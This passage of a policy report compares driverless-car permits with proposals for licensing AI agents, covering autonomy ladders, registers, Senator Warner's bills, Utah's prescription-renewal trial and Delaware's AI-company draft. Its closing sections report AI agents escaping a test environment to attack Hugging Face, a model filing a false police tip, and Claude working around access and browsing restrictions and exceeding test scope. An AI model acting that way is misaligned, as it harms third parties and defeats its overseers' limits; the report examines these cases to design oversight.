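| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | Sets policies and delegates the decisions |

The same number can mean different things in the two schemes. At level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user still approves consequential actions, whereas at A4 in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, nobody approves individual steps, even irreversible ones. A law that licensed "level 4 agents" would need its own definition of that term.

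ExxonMobil has kept two agents one level below what they could do. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, works out the cause and starts a repair job. A bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person monitors the agent and approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but ExxonMobil only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

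The company could promote both agents as it gets better at checking their work and reversing mistakes, and demote them if conditions change. But Zheng and colleagues set no number of hours or error rate for promotion, and the company that wants the work done also decides how much freedom the agent gets. Waymo's internal safety committee had a similar role in the spring of 2026, and its limits on freeway driving did not prevent the autumn incidents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers companies a comparable tool, a profile that records the conditions under which an agent may act.

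### A ladder for robots

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, go further and propose that each promotion require specified evidence. They work at Wybe Labs, the company developing the certification schemes they describe. A laboratory would test the AI model, and an independent body would certify the whole robot. The site operator and a named person would then authorize one robot to do one type of task at one site. The same robot could have more freedom in a warehouse than in a care home.

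Their worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts with provisional permission to work under supervision. To earn the next level, which they call conditional autonomy, it needs:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours caused by the robot's behaviour
- a score of at least 98 percent for following its fallback steps when something goes wrong, such as withdrawing to a safe position and calling the responsible person
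- no unresolved incident involving an injury or a near miss.

The robot must also keep meeting its conditions, or the scheme automatically suspends its permission and lowers it by one level. A minor injury or a near miss also brings automatic suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends the permission.

Automatic penalties would avoid delays like the one before California suspended Cruise. But they only work if someone reports the incident in full, which Cruise failed to do. If a care home loses the use of its robot after one near miss, the staff have a reason not to record near misses. Supervisors can also make the intervention rate look better by stepping in less often, a weakness it shares with the takeover count that California abandoned.

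The trial is also short. The limit works out at one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions happen at random at a steady rate, with m expected in 400 hours, the probability that a robot needs no more than one is e^(−m)(1 + m). A robot that needs help twice as often as the limit allows would still pass 41 percent of the time, while one exactly at the limit would fail 26 percent of the time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested whether these thresholds are right.

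Eide and Holt's treatment of software updates is more promising. A robot whose software changes only through tested releases can reach A4, the second-highest level. One that learns on the job can reach only A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet normally stays at A2, under supervision. No robot can reach the top level, because Eide and Holt think the evidence to support it does not exist yet.

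### Registers with an off-switch

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "Autonomy Passport". Before releasing an agent that could handle money, control devices or run code, a company would register it with the federal government. The registration would list what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it and whom to call in an emergency. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could quickly suspend an agent that caused trouble. A qualified professional would have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

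The passport resembles Texas's authorization more than California's permits, because the company describes its tests but does not have to reach a pass mark. The power to suspend is stronger than Texas's, since Texas must usually give a company time to fix the problem first. But the passport has no stages, so an agent would not get more freedom after a year without incidents.

Hadfield (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a more basic problem is knowing whom to sue. If someone told an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online, the agent might sign contracts with suppliers, rent warehouse space and hire people. A supplier it failed to pay might have no idea who was behind it. States solve this problem for companies by making them register an address for legal papers, and Hadfield wants a similar public registration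 for agents.

Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If the authorities revoked the registration, law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with the agent, so Hadfield calls revocation a form of "off-switch". Legislators could later add rules on how developers must train agents, and enforce those rules by revoking registrations. Hadfield also proposes a separate register for the most advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government in confidence about their training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard.

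Under Hadfield's third proposal, the government would license private companies to regulate developers. The government would set an outcome, such as a driverless-car accident rate below that of human drivers. The companies would compete to turn it into detailed requirements, and each developer would choose one as its regulator. To keep its licence, a company would have to keep showing that its methods achieved the outcome.

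Letting developers choose among private regulators would recreate the choice between strict and lenient states. A developer could pick the most lenient regulator, and regulators would have a commercial reason to be lenient. The government could prevent this only if it could measure outcomes well, which is difficult even for driverless cars.

### Senator Warner's bill

Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that the Virginia Democrat released in June, is largely a competition measure. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let people use outside agents to shop, post or change their settings. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* gives the example of a shopper who sends an outside agent to Amazon instead of using Amazon's own Alexa.

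The company behind the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC could let companies register by declaring that they comply. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not make clear whether the agent could start work in the meantime. A certified company would be presumed to meet its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. A certification body could not get most of its revenue from any one agent company or platform.

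Agents would owe their users duties that no contract could remove. They would have to protect users' data, follow instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep real-time records of their actions. They could not benefit themselves at a user's expense or use the data for advertising. The FTC could remove a company from the register for breaking these duties, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A platform could also shut out an agent for security reasons, but it would have to report why. The company would then have 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC.

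The draft could support a staged permit through a clause that lets the FTC set the scope of agents' access in particular commercial settings, taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety. The FTC could, for example, let new agents compare prices but ask for more evidence before they paid for anything. The draft does not require the FTC to create such stages.

Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in July, and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than the user expected, the user, the agent company, the platform or the hotel could have to bear the loss. The bill also does not cover agents that control a user's own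 browser and appear to the platform as the user, so a company might avoid the register by building one of these.

On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to a later investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Warner cited the attack to support his proposals. But the register would not have covered those agents, because they were still in testing and were not acting for consumers. The Autonomy Passport would also apply only from release. California, by contrast, requires a permit before a company's first test on a public road. A staged licence for agents would need rules for testing too, at least on how companies keep test agents out of other people's systems.

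Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer to this. It would require developers to put the most advanced models through a secure testing environment before deployment, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). In a call with reporters, Warner compared mandatory testing to safety standards for drugs and cars (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Those systems are very different, since a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

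Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. The article also reports that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

### Liability in place of a licence

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, draws on British law to assign liability for harm caused by AI agents. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility passes to the company behind the system. The paper applies this principle to five levels of agent autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, where they direct the work, and developers would bear more as users had less control.

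At level 5, a court might even apply strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Developers might then add approval steps to keep their agents at level 3 or 4, though no regulator had issued a licence. Interface does not want to free users from all liability, because they might run risky agents carelessly.

The British Act also requires authorization before a self-driving car goes on the road. Interface notes that AI agents need no equivalent authorization, so users must take more care in choosing an agent. It leaves open whether level 5 agents should need authorization for high-risk or open-ended uses.

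### Which proposals are staged permits?

Only Eide and Holt's scheme makes a machine earn more autonomy by meeting published thresholds at the level below.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | What earns more autonomy | What reduces or ends permission | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eide and Holt | One robot, one type of task, one site | Site operator and a named person, after outside certification | Supervised hours and a low intervention rate | Missed conditions and incidents, automatically | Staged permit |
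| Zheng and colleagues | An agent system within a company | The company | The company's judgment of risk | The company's judgment of risk | Internal stages |
| Feng and colleagues | An agent with set tools and environment | A third party | A new autonomy case and tests | A change to the agent or its environment | Graded certificate |
| Center for AI Policy | Agents that handle money, control devices or run code | Federal government | No stages | Suspension by CISA | Registration |
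| Hadfield | Agents that do business | A public registry | No stages | Revocation | Registration |
| Office of Sen. Mark Warner | Companies offering consumer agents | FTC | No required stages | Removal from the register, or refusal by a platform | Registration with duties |
| Interface | Harm caused by agents | Courts | Not applicable | Not applicable | Liability rule |

Eide and Holt's scheme lacks an important feature of California's system, an outside check on the final decision. The care home that wants to use the robot makes that decision, and the only outside check is at the certification stage.

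### The arguments over licensing

The case for licensing AI agents is much the same as for driverless cars. An agent can harm people who never chose to use it, and a lawsuit comes only after the damage. A company that needs permission has to show an authority some of its evidence, and it could lose that permission if it hides a failure. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences.

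Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He argues that licences protect established companies and discourage new ideas because they exclude everyone who doesn't have one. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Wheeler's experience, broadcasters gradually weakened the public duties attached to their licences while keeping the privileges.

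Radio is an unusual case, though, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away. California does not limit the number of driverless-car companies. Compliance costs can still favour large companies, since Waymo's parent can pay for 100,000 test miles more easily than a start-up can. But registration can also help newcomers, because a start-up that registered under Warner's bill would gain access to customers on platforms that might otherwise refuse its agent.

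Wheeler's warning about industry influence has some support in California, where companies lobbied for a narrower replacement for the takeover count and got one. But the agency that granted it also acted against both Cruise and Waymo, so the companies' influence had limits.

His practical objection is stronger for AI than for cars because people can download capable models for free and modify them. He therefore expects "pirate AI", like the unlicensed radio station the FCC once found running from a laptop in a Brooklyn attic. Hadfield's registration check would partly address this. An unregistered agent would struggle to sign a contract with a law-abiding business, but the check would not stop an agent from breaking in.

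It is also hard to decide which agents should need a licence. A threshold based on capability, like Altman's, would miss smaller systems that can still commit fraud. The Center for AI Policy's threshold might cover too many agents. Three-quarters of the agents surveyed in AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* specialized in using computers or in software engineering, so most of them could probably run code or control a device. Requiring separate permission for each use would be slow. Under Eide and Holt's scheme, 20 robots with two tasks each would need 40 permissions, and raising all 40 to the next level would take 16,000 supervised hours.

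A narrower rule, proposed in another AI Frontiers article, would require an agent to provide extra information before a risky act such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. The stages would depend on the action, so any agent could search the web, but it would have to provide more information before it handled money. Most low-risk uses would need no licence, which answers much of the complaint about cost.

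Wheeler would keep the other two parts of Altman's proposal, a specialist agency and enforceable standards, and apply the standards to everyone. The standards would limit a product's effects and leave its design to the maker. Even Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet FCC limits because it gave off a weak radio signal. Under this approach, the agency would not have to choose who may enter the market. But no one has agreed on comparable limits for agents, and an agency that acts only after a breach can be slow, as NHTSA often is with cars.

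Governments may also control releases without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes emerging "de facto licensing" for the most powerful American models. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The think tank objects that Congress had not explicitly authorized this and that the process was almost entirely secret. A licensing law could at least require published criteria and a prompt hearing like the one California offered Cruise.

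Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends gathering evidence before writing detailed rules. Its suggestions include regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator waives some rules for a limited time and scale. Sandboxes could help regulators find a measure for agents that is as useful as miles driven is for cars, such as failures per thousand payments. This would require companies to report how many tasks their agents attempted and how many went wrong. Arizona never required equivalent reports for driverless cars.

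## Are states already letting AI agents operate in stages?

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI agent built by the company Doctronic handle requests to renew prescriptions, in a trial with three phases that gradually reduce the role of human physicians. Delaware has drafted a law that would let an agent run a company, though without stages.

### How Utah's trial works

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for companies in a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division agrees not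 to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms.

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the label, checks the prescription against a national database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal and sends it to the patient's pharmacy. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the patient to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

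The agent can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one. These limits serve the same purpose as a driverless car's operating domain.

For the first 250 patients, a physician must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the agent sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

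The signed agreement requires physicians to review renewals for only 250 patients in total, but Dinsmore describes the first phase as the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes, so by Dinsmore's description physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals before the agent could act alone in all of them.

The agreement also sets no target that Doctronic has to reach, though it lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the agent. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two begins. Utah officials will have to decide what counts as consistent, much as California's DMV has to judge what happened during a company's test miles.

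### What 250 clean renewals would prove

Suppose physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test miles, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, the agent would make 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals.

| Reviewed renewals without an error | Error rate still possible | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
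| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An agent that got 1 renewal in 200 wrong would have a 29 percent chance of a clean first phase.

These figures assume one renewal per patient and average over all the drugs. The averaging is the bigger problem, because a drug taken by 1 patient in 100 would come up only two or three times in phase one and about 12 times in the first two phases. Twelve renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of 22 percent for that drug. The agent could therefore do well overall and still handle an uncommon, dangerous drug badly.

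### What the physicians found

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent.

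A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. If the same rate held for 100,000 recommended renewals, neither physician would have approved 3,000 of them on the information the agent had gathered. Most of these would probably not harm anyone, since a physician may withhold approval to ask for a blood test without having found a mistake.

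The 97 percent figure is also somewhat generous. The second review apparently covered only renewals that the first physician had questioned, so it could raise the agent's score but never lower it. A fairer method would send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician too.

The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. They judged the agent mainly on what it had asked and recorded, so it is hard for them to notice what it missed. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the agent cannot.

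The state released percentages but not the number of cases behind them. Agreement of 91 percent would be much weaker evidence if it came from 40 cases rather than 240. About seven months into the trial, Doctronic was still in phase one.

### What later monitoring must supply

In phase three, physicians review a random sample of renewals after patients have received the drug. Suppose the agent makes 240 errors in 100,000 renewals, the highest rate still plausible if it made no errors in the first two phases. Physicians would see about 24 of those errors if they reviewed 10 percent of renewals, and about 12 if they reviewed 5 percent.

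That may be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but random sampling will rarely catch mistakes with uncommon drugs. Physicians should review a larger share of cases involving riskier drugs, and the state should get separate figures for each drug.

Monitoring also has to cover what happens to the patients. Doctronic must report any harm of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who ends up in hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company. Yesil (2026) argues in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement between the agent and a physician shows that the agent followed the protocol, not that automated renewals prevent harm over time. To check for harm, Utah would need hospital or insurance records for these patients and for similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

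The monitoring also needs to track software changes. Physicians judged that the agent had been overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to them, or about 9 percent of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients waiting for a drug, but the tuned agent would approve cases that the old one passed to a physician, so the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence of its safety. California has the same problem with test miles driven on old software. Utah could ask for a brief return to full review for the types of cases affected.

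### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately in a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board, made up mostly of physicians, argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Without that check, it said, a patient who keeps renewing may stay on a poor treatment for years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

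The state refused the next day. Officials said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were getting the normal standard of care, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That is a good answer for phase one, but it does not address phase two, when the agent starts sending renewals to pharmacies before a physician has seen them.

Two weeks later the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the criticism. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. Under the proposal, patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician at about 90 days. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. The list was supposed to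 leave out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the original screening evidently missed some.

Critics also wanted the agent to see each patient's full medical record, because a pharmacy database shows only which drugs a patient has collected, not whether they have failing kidneys or were recently pregnant. The Office accepted that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have. But it pointed out that other prescribers often lack the full record too. For example, Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on their own files.

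The Office decided not to require access to patients' records, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It proposed that Doctronic advise patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines both.

The case for going ahead resembles the case for faster approval of driverless cars. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. If the agent removes some of that difficulty, delaying it harms patients. But about three months into the trial, the state had no solid evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases, according to the Office's progress page, *Doctronic AI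 Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state reported no serious safety incidents by then, though outside testers had found ways to deliberately misuse the system.

### Who pays for a wrong renewal?

The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that companies like Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's clinical decisions. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic had obtained malpractice cover. Doctronic's signed agreement does not require it, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has applicants submit their insurance policy before they negotiate terms. Adding the requirement to the agreement would be safer, since a company could otherwise let its cover lapse without breaking the contract.

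The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office's May memo proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries.

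The state also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the agent handled. The state's main remaining sanction is to end the agreement, which it can do at any time and for any reason. That is a much stronger power than Texas has over driverless cars.

### Other agents in Utah's sandbox

Utah has since admitted more companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists trials by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. According to Yesil, August AI and Nolla Health are moving into refills for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug.

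In some of Utah's trials, the AI system only advises a person. For example, dental hygienists in one trial use an AI tool to make certain diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic's agent goes further because it is meant to send prescriptions itself.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

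### Delaware's company without a human manager

Delaware's draft would create a new kind of business, the "Artificial Intelligence Company", with an AI agent as its manager. The agent could sign contracts and buy property for the company, which could sue and be sued in its own name. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that this gives the law a defined entity to hold responsible and liable for damages. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, a legal AI company that is leading the project with the Secretary's office.

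The text is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June. No legislator had introduced it by 19 November, but one seemed likely to do so in 2027.

Only a business organized in Delaware could apply to run a trial. It would describe what it wanted to test, the risks, the laws it wanted waived, and how it would wind the trial down. It would also have to prove it had enough capital and swear it could switch the agent off. The Secretary of State's office would have ten business days to make a recommendation, and a committee would normally decide within 30 days of the application. Any agency could block a waiver of its own rules.

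The committee would ask whether the applicant understood its agent well enough and had a sufficient plan for testing, monitoring and stopping it. The draft does not require results from earlier tests, and it has no stages for an agent to earn more freedom. One important limit is that the agent could deal only with other organizations, not individuals, and would first have to disclose that it was part of a temporary trial.

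The new company would be liable for its own debts. The business that owned it would not have to pay them if the company had adequate capital at the time of the act in question. The owner would lose this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the agent do business that the owner should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

Suppose an agent places a bad order that costs a supplier $2 million, and the agent's company has $300,000. If $300,000 counted as adequate capital, the supplier could collect no more than that unless one of the exceptions applied. The required amount of capital therefore matters a great deal, and the draft lets the Secretary of State set it.

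The draft does help the supplier in one respect. A court would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, so the supplier would not have to prove the agent's intent.

Each trial could last up to 24 months. The Secretary of State's office could suspend or revoke a trial immediately, and order the company dissolved, if the office had reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, a deceptive practice, activity outside the approved purpose or harm to the state's residents. The owner could appeal to the committee but not to a court. The draft does not mention a narrower restriction like the one California placed on Waymo, though the committee could attach conditions when it admitted a company.

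### Are the states competing?

Delaware is fairly open about letting AI agents operate in stages. More than a million businesses are registered there, and the state wants to keep its lead. Senator Stephanie Hansen said the sandbox would help by "putting Delaware ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote in April that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware, which also describes the liability shield as the incentive to take part.

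Delaware's proposal resembles Arizona's effort to attract Uber. But Arizona offered to let Uber operate without a permit, while Delaware would impose capital requirements and supervision in return for its shield. Patibanda-Sanchez also seems interested in learning, and told the state's AI commission that her office had "way more questions than any kind of answer", according to Government Technology.

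There is less evidence that Utah is competing. Its officials deny any interest in a company's profits, and the agreement bars Doctronic from mentioning it in advertising without approval. Doctronic approached Utah, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose the state partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox" and was friendly to technology. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona. A company whose product is illegal almost everywhere will naturally go to a state that can waive the ban, as driverless truck companies went to Texas while California kept them out.

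Utah does not seem to be racing to loosen its rules, though. It proposed tighter conditions within weeks of the medical board's letter and has since set up a joint working group with the board. It also tried to remove Doctronic's cap on damages, which a state that mainly wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do.

### What can other states learn from the trials?

Anyone can read Utah's agreement, the drug list, the board's complaint, the state's reply and the memo about risky drugs. An official in Arizona could use them to write a better first agreement, one that leaves out flecainide and settles the liability terms in advance.

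The results don't include a case count, so other states cannot work out how uncertain the 91 percent is, or what error rate the reviews leave possible. The federal crash reports similarly leave out the miles driven. Utah could publish the case count with almost no extra work, because Doctronic's monthly reports must already give the number of renewals accepted, refused and reviewed. Publishing the agreement rate that Utah expects before each phase would also let other states see whether Doctronic met it.

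Delaware's draft would make much less information public. Applications and reports from companies would not be public records, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. The committee could publish interim reports, but its only required report would be due six months after the last trial ended, which could be about three years after the programme began.

The draft keeps companies' records more secret than it needs to. Companies need some secrecy about how their agents work, and might not apply without it. But the draft lets the committee share their records with Delaware agencies, federal agencies and foreign regulators, and does not list regulators in other American states. The committee could make cooperation agreements with those regulators, but the draft does not specify that the agreements would give them access to the records. If an agent cheated its suppliers in Delaware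 and its owner then applied to a sandbox in Utah, Utah's officials might have to rely on the owner to tell them about the cheating.

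## Where does the comparison with cars fail?

Utah can supervise Doctronic's agent because the agent does one job, in a field where the state already decides who may work. An agent that browses the web, fills in forms and pays for things is much harder to supervise. Permits for driverless cars depend on physical facts that don't hold for AI agents. A car is in one place at a time, carries a number plate, covers miles that anyone can count, and leaves damage behind when it crashes.

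### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders, writing that it might have information about a case when it had none. Its developer, Anthropic, was testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators.

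The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Two days after that call, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the actions into four groups. Claude had exploited a software flaw on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data access, and bypassed limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, which fits what the police found. The tip is still a fair test of detection, because a more damaging one could have been submitted through the same form.

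### An agent has no single location

A driverless car in San Francisco is only on California's roads, and the police can tow it away. An AI agent may run in a data centre in one state, for a user in a second, on a website whose owner is in a third. All three states might claim authority over the agent, but there is no vehicle for them to seize.

A car company also has to decide to enter a state, so the state can set terms first. California makes companies tell local authorities which roads they will test on and when. Anthropic could not have given Philadelphia that kind of notice, because its test picked web pages at random.

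Orders that cover only some users are also harder to apply to AI models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models was aimed at foreign nationals. *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (B2B News, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The company presumably did so because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals. California could bar Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of its service alone because freeways are easy to distinguish from other streets. But the June shutdown also showed that a company hosting its own model can shut it off everywhere at once, much faster than a fleet of cars can be towed.

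The best way to deal with the problem of borders is to control access to the services that agents need. A bank or pharmacy has a known owner and location, and a licence it could lose. When an agent asks a bank to send money, the bank could check which company is behind the agent, whether that company may handle payments, and whether the amount is within its limit. If any check failed, the bank would refuse or ask its customer to confirm, wherever the agent was running.

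Checks of this kind also cover foreign developers. In a 2025 index of 67 agents, described by AI Frontiers, 67 percent of the developers were based in the United States and 12 percent in China. A licence that bound only American developers would have missed about a third of them. Hadfield likewise argues that if customers must check an AI model's registration, a foreign developer has to register the model to sell it in the country.

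Agents may be easier to govern than cars in one respect, because some of their mistakes are reversible. Banks can cancel or recover some mistaken payments, but nobody can reverse a crash. AI Frontiers lists undoing an agent's actions among the things that technical infrastructure for agents should provide.

Ordinary websites make poorer checkpoints. Most have no regulator and little money for security, and some have good reasons to accept anonymous visitors. A police tip line that demanded proof of identity would lose tips from frightened witnesses. A large shopping platform could easily run the checks, but might use them to keep out rivals' agents. Senator Warner's bill tries to prevent this by making platforms report why they refused an agent.

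### Tasks are harder to fence than roads

California requires a company to certify that its car cannot drive itself outside its operating domain. A car can check whether it is inside that domain by comparing its position with a map.

The Philadelphia test had a boundary too, but it consisted of written instructions. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred Claude from opening or signing in to accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A longer list would probably have prevented this tip, but nobody can list every harmful action possible on a random web page.

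The model also has to interpret written instructions. A false murder tip is arguably destructive because it could waste detectives' time, but the model submitted one anyway. A car under a similar rule would have to decide for itself whether each road counted as a freeway.

An agent may also look for a way around the boundary. Anthropic describes most of the actions in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. It's fine for a Waymo to take another street when it can't use the freeway, but an agent that finds another route to blocked data may be doing what the restriction was meant to prevent.

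Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5, acting as an agent, went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models to limit hacking.

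That is 21 percent of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this exercise was probably between 11 and 35 percent. This rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the task was hacking and the safeguards were off. But the exercise shows that describing a task to a capable agent does not reliably confine the agent to that task.

The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Like keeping Waymo's cars off freeways, these measures don't depend on the software's judgment. But an agent without the internet can't do most of what people want from it.

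A permit could instead limit what an agent is able to do. One agent might be able to read web pages but not submit forms. Another might have a payment card that works only with approved sellers and only up to $100. The card's issuer would enforce these limits, so they would hold even if the agent misread its instructions. Reading and acting are harder to separate than freeways and other roads, because on a badly built website even following a link can change a record.

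Limits like these are easiest to write for a single sector. In Utah's prescription trial, the permitted drugs fit on a list, and a pharmacist receives every renewal. Payments are similar, since each has an amount, a recipient and a bank on either side. Permits by sector are therefore the best answer to the problem of open-ended tasks, but a weak one for a general assistant, which is valuable because it can do tasks that nobody specified in advance.

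### Number plates and agent identifiers

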